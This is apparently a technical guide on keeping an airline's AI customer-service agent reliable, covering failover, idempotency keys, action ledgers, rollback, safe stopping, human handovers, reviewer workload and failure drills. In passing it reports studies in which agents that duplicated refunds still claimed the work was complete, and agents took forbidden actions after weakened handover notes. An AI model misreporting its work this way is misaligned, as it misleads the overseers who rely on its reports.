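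ilert's *OpenAI*, an account by a company that sells incident-management software, gives the timeline. Users began to have problems at 7:08 a.m. Pacific time. Engineers started redirecting traffic by hand at 7:46, and service was back to normal at 8:05, after 57 minutes. OpenAI's planned improvements included better failover and more failure testing of its retries and circuit breakers. The airline should test its backup at full load, because a provider that handles a few test calls may impose a rate limit when 139 arrive every minute.

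Two providers can also fail for the same reason. Suppose each is available 99.5% of the time, which means that each is down for about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, the chance that both are down at once is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

At least one provider is then available 99.9975% of the time, and both are down for only 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's outages hit both at once, the chance becomes

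0.1 × 0.005 + (0.9 × 0.005)² ≈ 0.00052

Availability falls to about 99.95%, with both providers down at the same time for more than four and a half hours a year. Shared outages cause nearly all of that downtime, so adding a third provider with the same weakness would hardly help.

Salesforce reports 99.99% availability for its system. Two providers with 99.5% availability each could achieve that only if fewer than 2% of outages hit both. Salesforce's providers may well be more reliable than that, but the example shows how much availability depends on how often both providers fail at once.

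Outages at competing companies can overlap. On 3 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI first reported problems between 6:23 and 7:45 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that all three had restored service by 10:07 and that their explanations didn't settle whether there was a common cause. Three independent providers, each available 99.5% of the time, would all be down together for about four seconds a year. The outages were partial, though. Claude's API was affected, but the reported problems at OpenAI were in ChatGPT and Codex, so it's unclear whether an airline using Claude, with OpenAI's API as a backup, would have lost both.

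Shared causes often lie outside the model providers. In November 2025, a networking company's faulty configuration made OpenAI's websites unavailable to some users for about three hours, although the OpenAI API kept working, according to OpenAI (2025). After an outage in July 2026, OpenAI planned to monitor shared network limits at an infrastructure provider more closely. The airline should list everything that its main and backup providers both depend on, such as a cloud region or network company.

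That list should include the airline's own software. If every model request passes through one gateway that is available 99.9% of the time, overall availability can't exceed 99.9%, no matter how many providers the gateway connects to. Switching to a backup can also fail, and if it fails one time in 20, that adds about two hours of downtime a year.

### Choosing a response

The table applies these responses to the airline's agent. The harness should try the first response and move to the second only if the problem remains.

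| Fault | First response | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup times out or returns a server error | Retry up to three times with growing, random waits | Open the breaker and use a dated copy |
| A service reports a rate limit | Wait longer, within the shared retry limit | Use a backup with spare capacity |
| A refund, cancellation or change times out | Check the outside record before doing anything else | Hold the action and pass it to staff |
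| A tool rejects an invalid value | Tell the model which value to correct | Stop after two corrections |
| A service refuses permission | Don't retry; tell the model to stop and report it | Pass the task to staff |
| A tool is down for a long time or no longer exists | Use a tested substitute | Offer a reduced service or pass the task to staff |
| The model's reply is empty or incomplete | Discard it and ask again once | Use the backup model |
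| The model provider is down | Use the same model at another host | Use a different model that can't issue refunds |
| The memory store is down | Continue the conversation from the cache | Stop before any action that depends on missing memory |
| A tool returns "success" without making the change | Read the record back, since neither retries nor the breaker will react | Try once more if the record is clearly unchanged, then pass the task to staff |
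| The run reaches a limit | Start no new changes | End the run safely and tell staff what remains |

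## Rolling back and reconciling actions in outside systems

The airline's agent has cancelled Ben's seat and sent a request to refund £110 to the card, but the connection drops before the payment service replies. The request may never have arrived, the service may have paid but its reply was lost, or the service may still be processing the request and will pay in a minute. The harness receives the same timeout in all three cases, so no fixed response is always right.

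| Response | The request never arrived | The service has paid | The service will pay soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the refund | Correct: the customer gets £110 | Wrong: the customer gets £220 | Wrong: the customer gets £220 |
| Assume success | Wrong: the customer waits for money that never comes | Correct | Correct |
| Stop | No refund, and nobody knows | £110 paid, and nobody knows | £110 arrives later, and nobody knows |

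Databases have recovery procedures for determining whether an action took effect, but outside tools usually don't (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*). The outcome stays unknown unless the tool lets the harness look it up or safely repeat the request.

### Why restoring the agent doesn't restore the payment

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as the conversation, its notes and its place in the task. If a run crashes or goes wrong, the harness can load an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. This worked in Dubey's repair experiment, where no refund or cancellation had happened before the rollback. But a checkpoint covers only what the harness controls, which doesn't include the payment service's records.

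Checkpoints can also be too far apart. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) describes a tool that calls a service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the program crashes after sending the email, restarting from the last checkpoint repeats all three actions. Van Dongen's company sells software that records each action separately, which would let the tool resume at the database write. Recording each action makes repeats less likely but doesn't rule them out, since the program can still crash between sending the email and recording that it did.

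Restoring an agent can also defeat a service's protection against duplicate requests. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and generates a unique reference number for the payment. The run later crashes, and the framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the money again with a new reference number. The bank recognises duplicates by their reference number, so it treats this as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

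This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The trials used only one model and a simulated bank, and with so few trials the true rate could be as low as 74%. But the result is unsurprising, because the agent had no record of the old number and generated a new one. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

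The paper also treats this as a security problem, because someone could trigger a restore on purpose. A restored agent may also hold a single-use approval that it has already used, so the service that accepts approvals has to keep its own list of used ones.

They propose keeping a log, outside the agent, of every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the intent was the same, the software would return the recorded result without acting again. If it was different, the software would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. They have not built this, and the comparing model could make mistakes. An easier option for the airline is to have its harness create the reference number, since the harness already has the booking, the passenger and the amount.

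### Preventing a repeat doesn't reveal what happened

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured these protections separately. The full system checked authority before each action, kept a ledger of planned and completed actions, and gave each action a fixed idempotency key that the target system recognised. After a crash, it reconciled by checking the target's records. It also sealed a log of each action so that tampering would show. Xu judged the results against the target's own list of what had happened.

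Two models had each answered 24 invented cases twice, and Xu replayed these 96 responses in 7,513 trials on Windows and another 7,513 on Linux. The trials covered ten classes of fault:

- **Before the action:** invalid authority, a crash after the system had reserved the action in its ledger, and a crash just before the action took effect.
- **After the action:** a lost or delayed reply, and a crash before the system recorded completion.
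- **In the records:** a failure to write the log, a failure to mark the action complete, and tampering.
- **Stops and repeats:** a pause or sudden stop, and a replayed request.

On each platform, three simpler systems each repeated the action 117 times in 200 trials with a crash or a replayed request. The full system never repeated it.

A later set of 100 trials with lost or delayed replies shows why the simpler systems didn't repeat everything. They repeated all 66 actions that added an alert or updated a ticket, but none of the 34 that moved a case from one state to another, because the target first checked that the case was still in the old state. Some of the 66 repeats were harmless, since updating a ticket twice can have the same result as updating it once. The airline's booking service can use the same check by accepting "move from the 08:15 to the 18:40" only while the customer is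 on the 08:15, so that a repeated request fails harmlessly.

Xu then switched off reconciliation and left the other protections on. No action happened twice, but after all 100 crashes that occurred after an action and before it was recorded, the system couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. In the airline's case, the customer would receive exactly £110, but the agent couldn't confirm the payment. With reconciliation on, the system resolved all 100 cases.

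This result depends partly on the design of Xu's system, which reported an unfinished action as ambiguous and did not send it again. Some services return the original result when they receive a repeated key. With those services, resending the request with the same key would probably also have resolved the ambiguity.

Removing the ledger and its related functions left all 170 actions with no record of completion and cut successful recoveries from 300 out of 300 to 200. Xu removed four functions at once, so the test can't show which of them mattered. The authority check by itself blocked all 100 unauthorised actions with no measurable loss of speed.

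The full system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one: 3.0 versus 20.6 on Windows, and 42 versus 319 on Linux. That is still fast enough for the airline, whose 2,000 daily refunds would take 11 minutes at three per second. Unfinished work is a bigger problem. When the log failed, the full system left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it would not mark them complete without evidence. That policy is sensible for refunds, provided somebody then resolves the ones left open.

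The thousands of trials contain only 42 distinct actions, and Xu built both the system and its target. The trials are good evidence of what each protection does, but not of how often these faults occur in practice.

### A sequence that survives a crash

The airline's harness can handle each refund as follows.

1. **Record the intention.** Before it sends anything, the harness writes "refund £110 to the card ending 4417 for Ben's cancelled seat" to a ledger. The ledger has to sit outside the agent's checkpoints, or restoring the agent would erase the entry.
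2. **Fix the key.** The harness creates one idempotency key for this entry and stores it there. The model never writes or changes the key.
3. **Act.** The harness marks the entry as sent and then sends the request with its key.
4. **Record the result.** The harness saves the payment service's reply and reference number.
5. **Reconcile after a crash.** The harness finds every entry without a result and checks the payment service before it repeats anything.

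*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If each block lasts five minutes, a refund sent at 10:04:50 and repeated at 10:05:10 gets two different keys, and the customer may be paid twice. A key based only on the amount and the card would also block a legitimate second refund of £110 next month. Tying the key to the ledger entry avoids both problems.

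The check in step 5 has to confirm that a refund exists and that its amount, card and passenger are correct. Otherwise, a partial refund of £50 would count as complete. What the harness does next depends on where the crash happened.

| When the crash happened | Ledger | Payment service | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it sent the request | Intended | No refund | Sends the request with the stored key |
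| After it sent the request | Sent | £110 refunded | Saves the reference and doesn't send again |
| After it sent the request | Sent | No refund | Sends again with the same key |
| After it sent the request | Sent | No clear answer | Waits, checks again, then passes the case to staff |
| After it saved the result | Complete | No need to check | Continues with the next step |

The fourth row matters when records take time to update. The third row is safe only if the payment service recognises keys. Without a key, a refund that seems to be missing may just not have been recorded yet.

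### When the request is still on its way

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows how often even the strongest models run into this problem. Li ran nine models through 25,930 tasks with six simulated services, such as billing, email and support tickets. The instructions were for each action to happen exactly once, and Li counted every action that took effect.

When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. They normally looked up the record before trying again. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. They checked for a record, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both went through. When the network itself delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of cases, as no error appeared and the agent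 had no reason to check.

More careful checking can't fully solve this. When a refund request times out, it may have been lost, or the payment service may still process it an hour later. Until then, every lookup returns the same result in both cases. A lost request must eventually be sent again for the customer to get the money, but any rule that does this will also send a duplicate if the original is delayed long enough. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one action unless the service has a known limit on how long a request may take.

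Waiting works well if there is a short limit. The table compares waiting with using keys for requests that were still in progress, showing how often each required action happened exactly once and how many simulated minutes a task took.

| Policy | Original takes 90 seconds | Original takes 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
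| Wait an hour, then check | Not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Every service accepts keys | 91% (0.9 min) | 92% (0.9 min) |

Keys did better than an hour's wait when delays varied, and they added no waiting time. Retries that reused the original key produced no duplicates. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when retrying, for example by adding "retry1" to the end. The ledger prevents both mistakes. In a comparison of four models, keys also cut duplicates caused by double delivery from 74% to 7%.

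Some protections made results worse. A client library that retried automatically cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because after a lost reply it repeated the action before the model received any message. In another test, the harness told the model that the harness would check before allowing any repeat. GPT-6 Sol then referred 3% of unclear cases to a person, down from 12%, and its duplicates on requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%. It is better to tell the model only that the outcome is unknown.

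A poor lookup can lead to more duplicates than no lookup. The leading models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions on services where they could look up the record but had no key. They duplicated only 13% where they had neither, because they usually asked a person. In 90% of the tasks with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the work, so the airline can't rely on the agent's closing messages to find second refunds.

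The services were simulated, and Li chose the range of delays. Before relying on waiting, the airline should ask its payment provider how long a request can remain in progress. It should also ask how long the provider stores keys, because a key gives no protection after the provider deletes it.

### Undoing one action with another

Once the harness has checked what happened, the action may turn out to have been wrong. Outside systems rarely offer a way to undo an action, so the harness has to take a compensating action, which offsets the first one. The usual way to organise this is the saga pattern, which dates from 1987. Each step of a task has a compensating action chosen in advance, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

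Here is a saga for moving Ana to an evening flight.

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve a seat on the evening flight | Release the seat |
| 2. Charge the change fee | Refund the fee |
| 3. Release the morning seat | Reserve it again, if nobody has taken it |

If the card payment fails, the harness releases the evening seat and Ana keeps her morning flight. The harness releases the morning seat last because that step is the hardest to reverse. Compensating actions can also time out or happen twice, so each one needs its own ledger entry and key.

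The software should confirm the outcome of an action before compensating for it. Suppose the £110 refund times out and the harness tries to reverse it by charging the card £110. If the refund never went through, the customer is £110 worse off.

Some losses can't be reversed. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the total €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses €900 on a trip that won't happen. Checking both prices before booking either would have prevented this. People may also act on a result before the software reverses it. If Ana has booked an airport hotel because of her new flight time, restoring her old flight doesn't cancel the hotel.

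*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for prompting a model to find the compensating action that undoes each tool's changes, since the model may invent one. The airline has only a few tools that change records, so its staff can choose the compensating actions themselves.

### Keeping actions reversible

Delaying the irreversible part of an action is often easier than compensating for it later. Railway introduced a 48-hour delay on deletions after customers lost data. This is an example of soft deletion, in which the system hides something first and destroys it later. The airline could use similar designs.

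| Action | Reversible version | When it becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Change a flight | Hold the new seat and keep the old one | When the payment succeeds and the harness has checked the booking |
| Cancel a booking | Mark it as cancelled but keep the seat for 15 minutes | When the 15 minutes end |
| Refund a card | Put the refund in a queue | When the end-of-run checks pass |
| Email an itinerary | Save it as a draft | When the booking record matches the draft |

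An airline can't sell a seat to anyone else while it is on hold, so holds need an expiry time. Otherwise, a crashed run could block a seat indefinitely.

Several research systems build these delays into the harness. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) divides actions into those the software can hold back, those it can compensate for and those it can't reverse. It delays irreversible actions until it has confirmed that no earlier conflicting work is still to come. *Cordon* (2026) also holds outside actions until they pass validation. It guarantees true rollback only for data the harness controls. Once an action has gone out, it can only compensate for the action or record it for later review.

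The airline will have to describe whether its own tools' actions have a hold, a status lookup or a compensating action. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's standard labels can give hints, such as that a tool is safe to repeat, but they can't fully describe these three features.

Blocking every action that is hard to undo is a cruder approach. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scored actions from 1, for an exact and certain reversal, down to 0, for an irreversible one, with a deduction for losses such as a cancellation fee. A sequence of actions received the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocked anything below 0.80. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, this raised the average task score of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. It lowered the scores of the two stronger models by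 0.07 and 0.12, and on retail tasks five of the six models did worse. Capable agents are more often right to take an irreversible step, so a block is more likely to stop them from doing the correct thing. The airline would probably do better to delay such steps and check them.

### When part of a run can be rolled back

Restarting a whole run wastes work, so a harness may instead roll back only the part that failed. This becomes risky once a later part has used the result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that finds possible meeting times and then sends invitations for one of them. If the search turns out to have used an out-of-date calendar, the software can restore the agent and search again. But the invitations have already gone out, and the new results may not include the time in them.

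DART allows a partial rollback only if it passes five tests:

- The software can identify exactly which subtask failed.
- It has a checkpoint that belongs to that subtask.
- Restoring the checkpoint repeats nothing outside the subtask.
- No later work that has already taken effect used the subtask's result.
- The rollback doesn't cross an action that the rules class as irreversible.

If several checkpoints pass, DART uses the latest one. If none passes, it refuses the partial rollback and restarts the whole task.

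Yang and colleagues tested this on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks in which earlier progress had to survive the rollback. Returning to the start of the failed subtask never worked. DART always succeeded and repeated only one or two actions. Restarting the whole task also succeeded but repeated 16 to 29 actions. A simpler method that returned to a fixed stage of the task worked in two of the three areas and repeated four or five actions. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, failed in the scheduling case when using its own restore function.

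In a wider check of 47 failures, DART allowed 35 partial rollbacks and blocked 12. The researchers judged none of the 35 unsafe and none of the 12 blocks unnecessary. With so few cases, up to about 8% of the rollbacks it allows could still be unsafe. People also have to specify in advance where each subtask begins and ends and what it passes on. DART responds only to explicitly reported failures, so it would not react to the booking tool's false "success".

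Restarting the whole task isn't safe for the airline, although Yang and colleagues call it safe. If the run has already paid a refund, starting again could pay a second one unless the ledger and its keys prevent it. The airline can still use the fourth test. If the agent chose a seat from an out-of-date map and has already emailed the itinerary, the harness has to correct the email as well as choose again.

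### What the agent should remember

A restored agent that remembers nothing may repeat its mistake, as it would have in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. But keeping its full memory may lead it to rely on facts that are no longer true. Two recent methods therefore add a note about the failed attempt.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it is stuck. The software restores the conversation and the files in the agent's workspace to the same moment, then adds a note the agent has written about what it tried and learned. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks without this method and 87.8% with it. The table shows the results of removing one part of the method at a time.

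| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than never rewinding, because the agent lost its record of changes that were still in place. The airline has the same problem whenever it restores an agent after a refund, since AgentRewind can't undo calls to outside services either. The agents in this test also had unusually good feedback. After each submission, an automatic check identified which requirement they had failed. The airline's nearest equivalent is an end-state check.

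*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter limits on what the note may contain. In its method, rollback-induced reflection, the agent can request a rollback, but a separate reviewer decides whether to grant it and also checks the run at intervals. The software then picks the latest checkpoint that removes the obstacle. The note keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason the last one failed. It leaves out claims about the current state, such as "I am holding the thermometer", because the rollback has made them false.

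In simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded in 76.75% of tasks, compared with 70.48% for the note alone, 69.37% for rollback alone, and 67.89% for a standard agent with no recovery method. Each part helped a little, but more than half of the gain came from combining them. On general research questions with a newer model, however, an agent that only reflected on its mistakes scored slightly higher than the full method, 52.63% against 50.66%.

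The rule about leaving out current facts works in a simulator because the rollback restores everything, but at the airline some of those facts remain true. If the agent has refunded £110 and the harness then returns the agent to an earlier step, the customer still has the money, and an agent with no record of the refund may try to pay it again. The harness should therefore separate the agent's earlier information into facts the rollback changed and facts it left unchanged.

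| What the agent knew before the restore | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| "The £110 refund went through" | Keeps it, with the payment reference from the ledger |
| "Seat 14C is free" | Drops it, and the agent looks again |
| "The partner airline's tool rejects dates without a year" | Keeps it as a lesson |
| "Ana agreed to £110 on the card and £90 in vouchers" | Keeps it, with her exact words |
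| "The fare rules allow a full refund", which caused the failure | Drops it and notes why it was wrong |

The conversation with the customer is also an outside system. Ana has already read every message from the abandoned attempt. If one of them promised a full refund, the restored agent needs that message in its context to correct it.

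## Stopping safely, handing over to a person and rehearsing the whole response

When retries, backups and rollbacks can't complete a task, the harness has to end the run and usually pass the case to a person. Halting the agent isn't safe by itself, because some of its actions may be half-done.

### What to finish, reverse or freeze

The harness should finish an action if the customer has agreed to it and the airline owes it. It should reverse a wrong action if the reversal is certain to work, and freeze any action whose outcome is unknown.

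| State when the run stops | What the harness does | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| No record has changed | Ends the run | Nothing has changed, and the original flight stands |
| Ben's seat is cancelled, but his refund hasn't gone out | Finishes: sends the £110 and the £90 voucher credit | The seat is cancelled, with both amounts |
| The agent cancelled Ana's seat by mistake, and the airline is still holding it | Reverses: restores the seat | Ana still has her seat |
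| The refund request got no reply | Freezes: sends nothing until it has checked the payment record | The refund is unconfirmed, and when to expect an answer |
| The evening seat is on hold, but the fee hasn't gone through | Freezes: keeps both seats until the hold expires | The morning flight stands for now, and when the hold ends |

Code with fixed rules should make these choices, because the model may have caused the stop. The choices should also depend on the reason for the stop. If an alarm concerns the amount of Ben's refund, the harness should freeze the refund instead of finishing it.

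The message to the customer should be based on the records. For the unconfirmed refund, it could read: "Ben's seat is cancelled. We haven't yet confirmed his £110 refund, so please don't request it again. A colleague will email you by 3 p.m." Without the second sentence, a worried customer may start a new chat and receive a second refund from another run.

### Making sure a stop takes effect

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes what an agent should do after a stop signal: make no more changes, hold or cancel queued ones, save its place, report its status and wait for clearance. But the software that runs the agent may not enforce these steps. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks with small programs that involved no model. In all six, some tool calls still took effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled.

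Approval gates, which pause a run until a person decides, had a more serious gap. In all five frameworks with such a gate, an action that didn't need approval went ahead while another from the same step was waiting for it. For example, an agent might ask in one step to cancel a seat, which needs approval, and to refund the card, which doesn't. If staff then refuse the cancellation, the customer has both the seat and the money. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the gate took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled after it did.

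These tests show that a stop can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail at an airline. When Khan ran the frameworks with models on tasks written to expose the gap, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action. On ordinary tau-bench tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the gap had no effect.

Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't block an action that bypasses it. The airline's ledger of intended actions could do the same job by refusing new entries from a stopped run. The harness still has to reconcile any request that was already sent, because it can't be recalled.

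*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that, in all three trials, reported an interrupted command as "aborted before completion" even though the command kept running and finished. The paper recommends testing a stop at every stage of a run, including while a tool is working, during the wait before a retry and while an approval request is open. It also recommends repeating the test 30 times at the stages most prone to timing errors. By the rule of three, 30 repeats without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 10%, so the airline should repeat the test more than 30 times for refunds.

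### When stopping does harm

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation rose sharply, and the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars.

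*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives more detail. Waymo had 829 cars in the area, and they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

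Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, since stopping to request a check is sensible when one car can't determine how to proceed. It became harmful when hundreds of cars did it at once and too few people were available to respond. Nobody knows how many collisions the checks prevented, so the figures don't show that the cars should have driven on without them. SFMTA also cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

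A storm could do the same to the airline. If staff handle every edge case at five minutes each, the usual 100 a day take about eight hours. A storm that brought ten times as many would create about 83 hours of work on a day when staff are already busy, and other customers would be taking the remaining seats in the meantime.

The airline therefore needs a default for when nobody answers. It could hold a seat for a waiting customer, extend the deadline for free changes, and let the agent continue with simple requests, but it should never treat silence as approval. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could proceed more decisively, and it has since set up a system for prioritizing problems, according to SFCTA.

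### What the person needs to receive

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum contents of a handover: the original goal word for word, what the agent has done and tried, why it is escalating, enough saved state to resume, and suggestions labelled as suggestions. The airline should also list any uncertain actions and say how much time is left. The table shows a handover after the booking tool has twice returned a false "success".

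| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | STOP: do not confirm the 18:40 flight until the booking record shows it |
| Goal | "Please move me from the 08:15 to the 18:40 tomorrow." |
| Actions taken | The customer accepted a £40 change fee at 10:02. The payment record shows no charge. |
| Uncertain actions | Change requests at 10:03 and 10:04, both with the reply "success" |
| Contrary evidence | The booking record still showed the 08:15 at 10:05 |
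| Time left | Three seats remain on the 18:40. The customer expects an answer by 10:30. |
| Suggestion | Check the booking again, then make the change by hand |

The status comes first because summaries tend to weaken warnings. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave one model a task that it had to block, such as sending a document without the required approval. When a second model received only an ordinary handover note, it took the forbidden action in 54.2% of cases. The note might still mention the missing approval, but as a formality.

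In a separate comparison, the second model took the forbidden action in 81.2% of cases when nobody repaired the notes. Adding an explicit stop label cut this to zero, while adding only the missing requirement cut it to 73.4%. The recipients were models told to treat mere caveats as non-binding, so people may well be more careful. Still, a label takes almost no effort to add, and the harness can fill in most of the other fields from its ledger and logs instead of relying on the agent's summary.

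Staff may also receive a note without understanding it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) examined support products from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that pass the conversation or a summary to a person, and found no evidence that any of them check whether the person has understood the case. The airline could require staff to enter the customer's current flight before closing a case, which would force them to look at the booking record.

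### How many alarms people can handle

The monitor and its false alarms would produce 1,774 alarms a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, that would take

1,774 × 5 / 60 ≈ 148 hours

That would fill the eight-hour shifts of more than 18 people. Only 108 of the alarms would be real, so finding each real failure would take 82 minutes of staff time. The table compares ways to reduce this workload, using the detection rates from Dubey's tests.

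| What people review | Cases a day | Hours a day | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every monitor alarm | 1,774 | 148 | 108 |
| Every monitor alarm, in two minutes each | 1,774 | 59 | 108 |
| Alarms on runs with a refund | 355 | 30 | 22 |
| Alarms that a model judge also flags | 146 | 12 | 59 |
| Alarms where an automatic lookup finds a wrong record | Up to 108 | Up to 9 | Up to 108 |
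| Flags from the fixed checks, after an automatic repair attempt | 106, plus any false alarms | 9 or more | 106 |

The third row assumes that a fifth of runs include a refund and that alarms are spread evenly. The fifth assumes that a lookup finds a problem only in runs that have failed. The lookup would miss bad advice that leaves the records correct. The last row assumes that the 45% repair rate also applies to the airline.

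The last two options are the best because software does the first review and people receive only cases with specific evidence of a problem. Together, these options would take at most 18 hours a day if the fixed checks raise few false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a reviewer given only a risk score must either repeat the investigation or trust the score.

More review can make a system less safe, because tired people approve things without reading them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. Both failure rates are high because the test actions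 were deliberately difficult.

On that curve, someone at the airline who reviewed 96 alarms in a shift would reach the curve's minimum at the 65th and catch about 57% of real failures overall. But this result follows from a curve that Turan invented, so the simulation can't show where the limit is for real staff.

The airline can measure that limit by slipping known failures into the queue and counting how many the staff catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds that load, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. The airline could pause seat upgrades, for example, so that staff can deal with cancelled flights.

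### Why recovery needs rehearsal

Recovery code rarely runs, so its defects can stay hidden for months. If the airline updates its harness every week and its main model goes down twice a year, it makes about 26 updates between uses of the backup, and any of them could break the backup.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined the damage such defects do in ordinary software, using 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the other failures.

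Many of the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or only wrote it to a log. In one case, a database removed the record of a table it was trying to split, logged that the split had failed and carried on, so the data was lost. In another, a programmer had left a "TODO" comment where the recovery code belonged, and a rare restart disabled a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

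The study doesn't show that recovery code usually fails, because errors that the software handled correctly never became failure reports. It also predates AI agents and mostly concerns explicit errors, so it offers little guidance on false successes. But a harness is ordinary software, so the study's testing advice still applies. Yuan and colleagues recommend designing a test that forces each piece of error-handling code to run, since random faults may never reach it. The airline can write one such test for every response its harness should make.

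Tests of single handlers don't show whether the alarms, the harness and the staff work together. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least once a month and a "game day" every quarter. On a game day, the operations team causes failures in a realistic environment and practises its response. Each experiment needs written criteria for which backup should take over, how much service may decline and how long recovery may take. AWS sells a fault-injection service and gives no evidence that a month is the right interval, but the airline could reasonably start with monthly experiments and also test after every major update.

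### A full drill on the false success

The airline can plan its drill in this order.

1. **Hypothesis.** If the booking tool starts returning "success" without saving, no customer receives a false confirmation, and everyone has the right flight within an hour.
2. **Limited scope.** The drill uses a test copy of the booking and payment systems, with one simulated customer a minute. Real staff handle the cases, without knowing the fault in advance.
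3. **Abort condition.** The person running the drill ends it if any request reaches a live system or if staff are needed for a real incident. They test the off switch beforehand.
4. **Fault.** A proxy answers every flight change with a realistic "success" and forwards nothing.
5. **Observation.** The team records each false reply, alarm, message and human action with its time.
6. **Repair.** The team fixes whatever made the hypothesis fail.
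7. **Regression test.** Each defect becomes an automatic test, and AWS recommends blocking any release that fails one.

Here is how an invented drill might go.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The proxy switches the fault on. |
| 10:01 | The first false "success" arrives. The harness reads the booking back, tries once more, finds the old flight again and hands the case to staff. |
| 10:06 and 10:09 | In two runs, the lookup times out. The harness logs the error and sends the agent's message anyway, so two customers read that their new flight is confirmed. |
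| 10:12 | A member of staff opens a third similar case and calls the engineer on duty. The circuit breaker hasn't opened, because every call returned "success". |
| 10:16 | The engineer switches off flight changes for the agent. The fault has affected 16 runs. |
| 10:20 | The engineer identifies the booking tool as the cause, and the person running the drill removes the fault. |
| 10:25 | The harness compares all 16 requests with the booking records and finds the two misinformed customers. |
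| 10:36 | All 16 customers have the right flight and an accurate message. |
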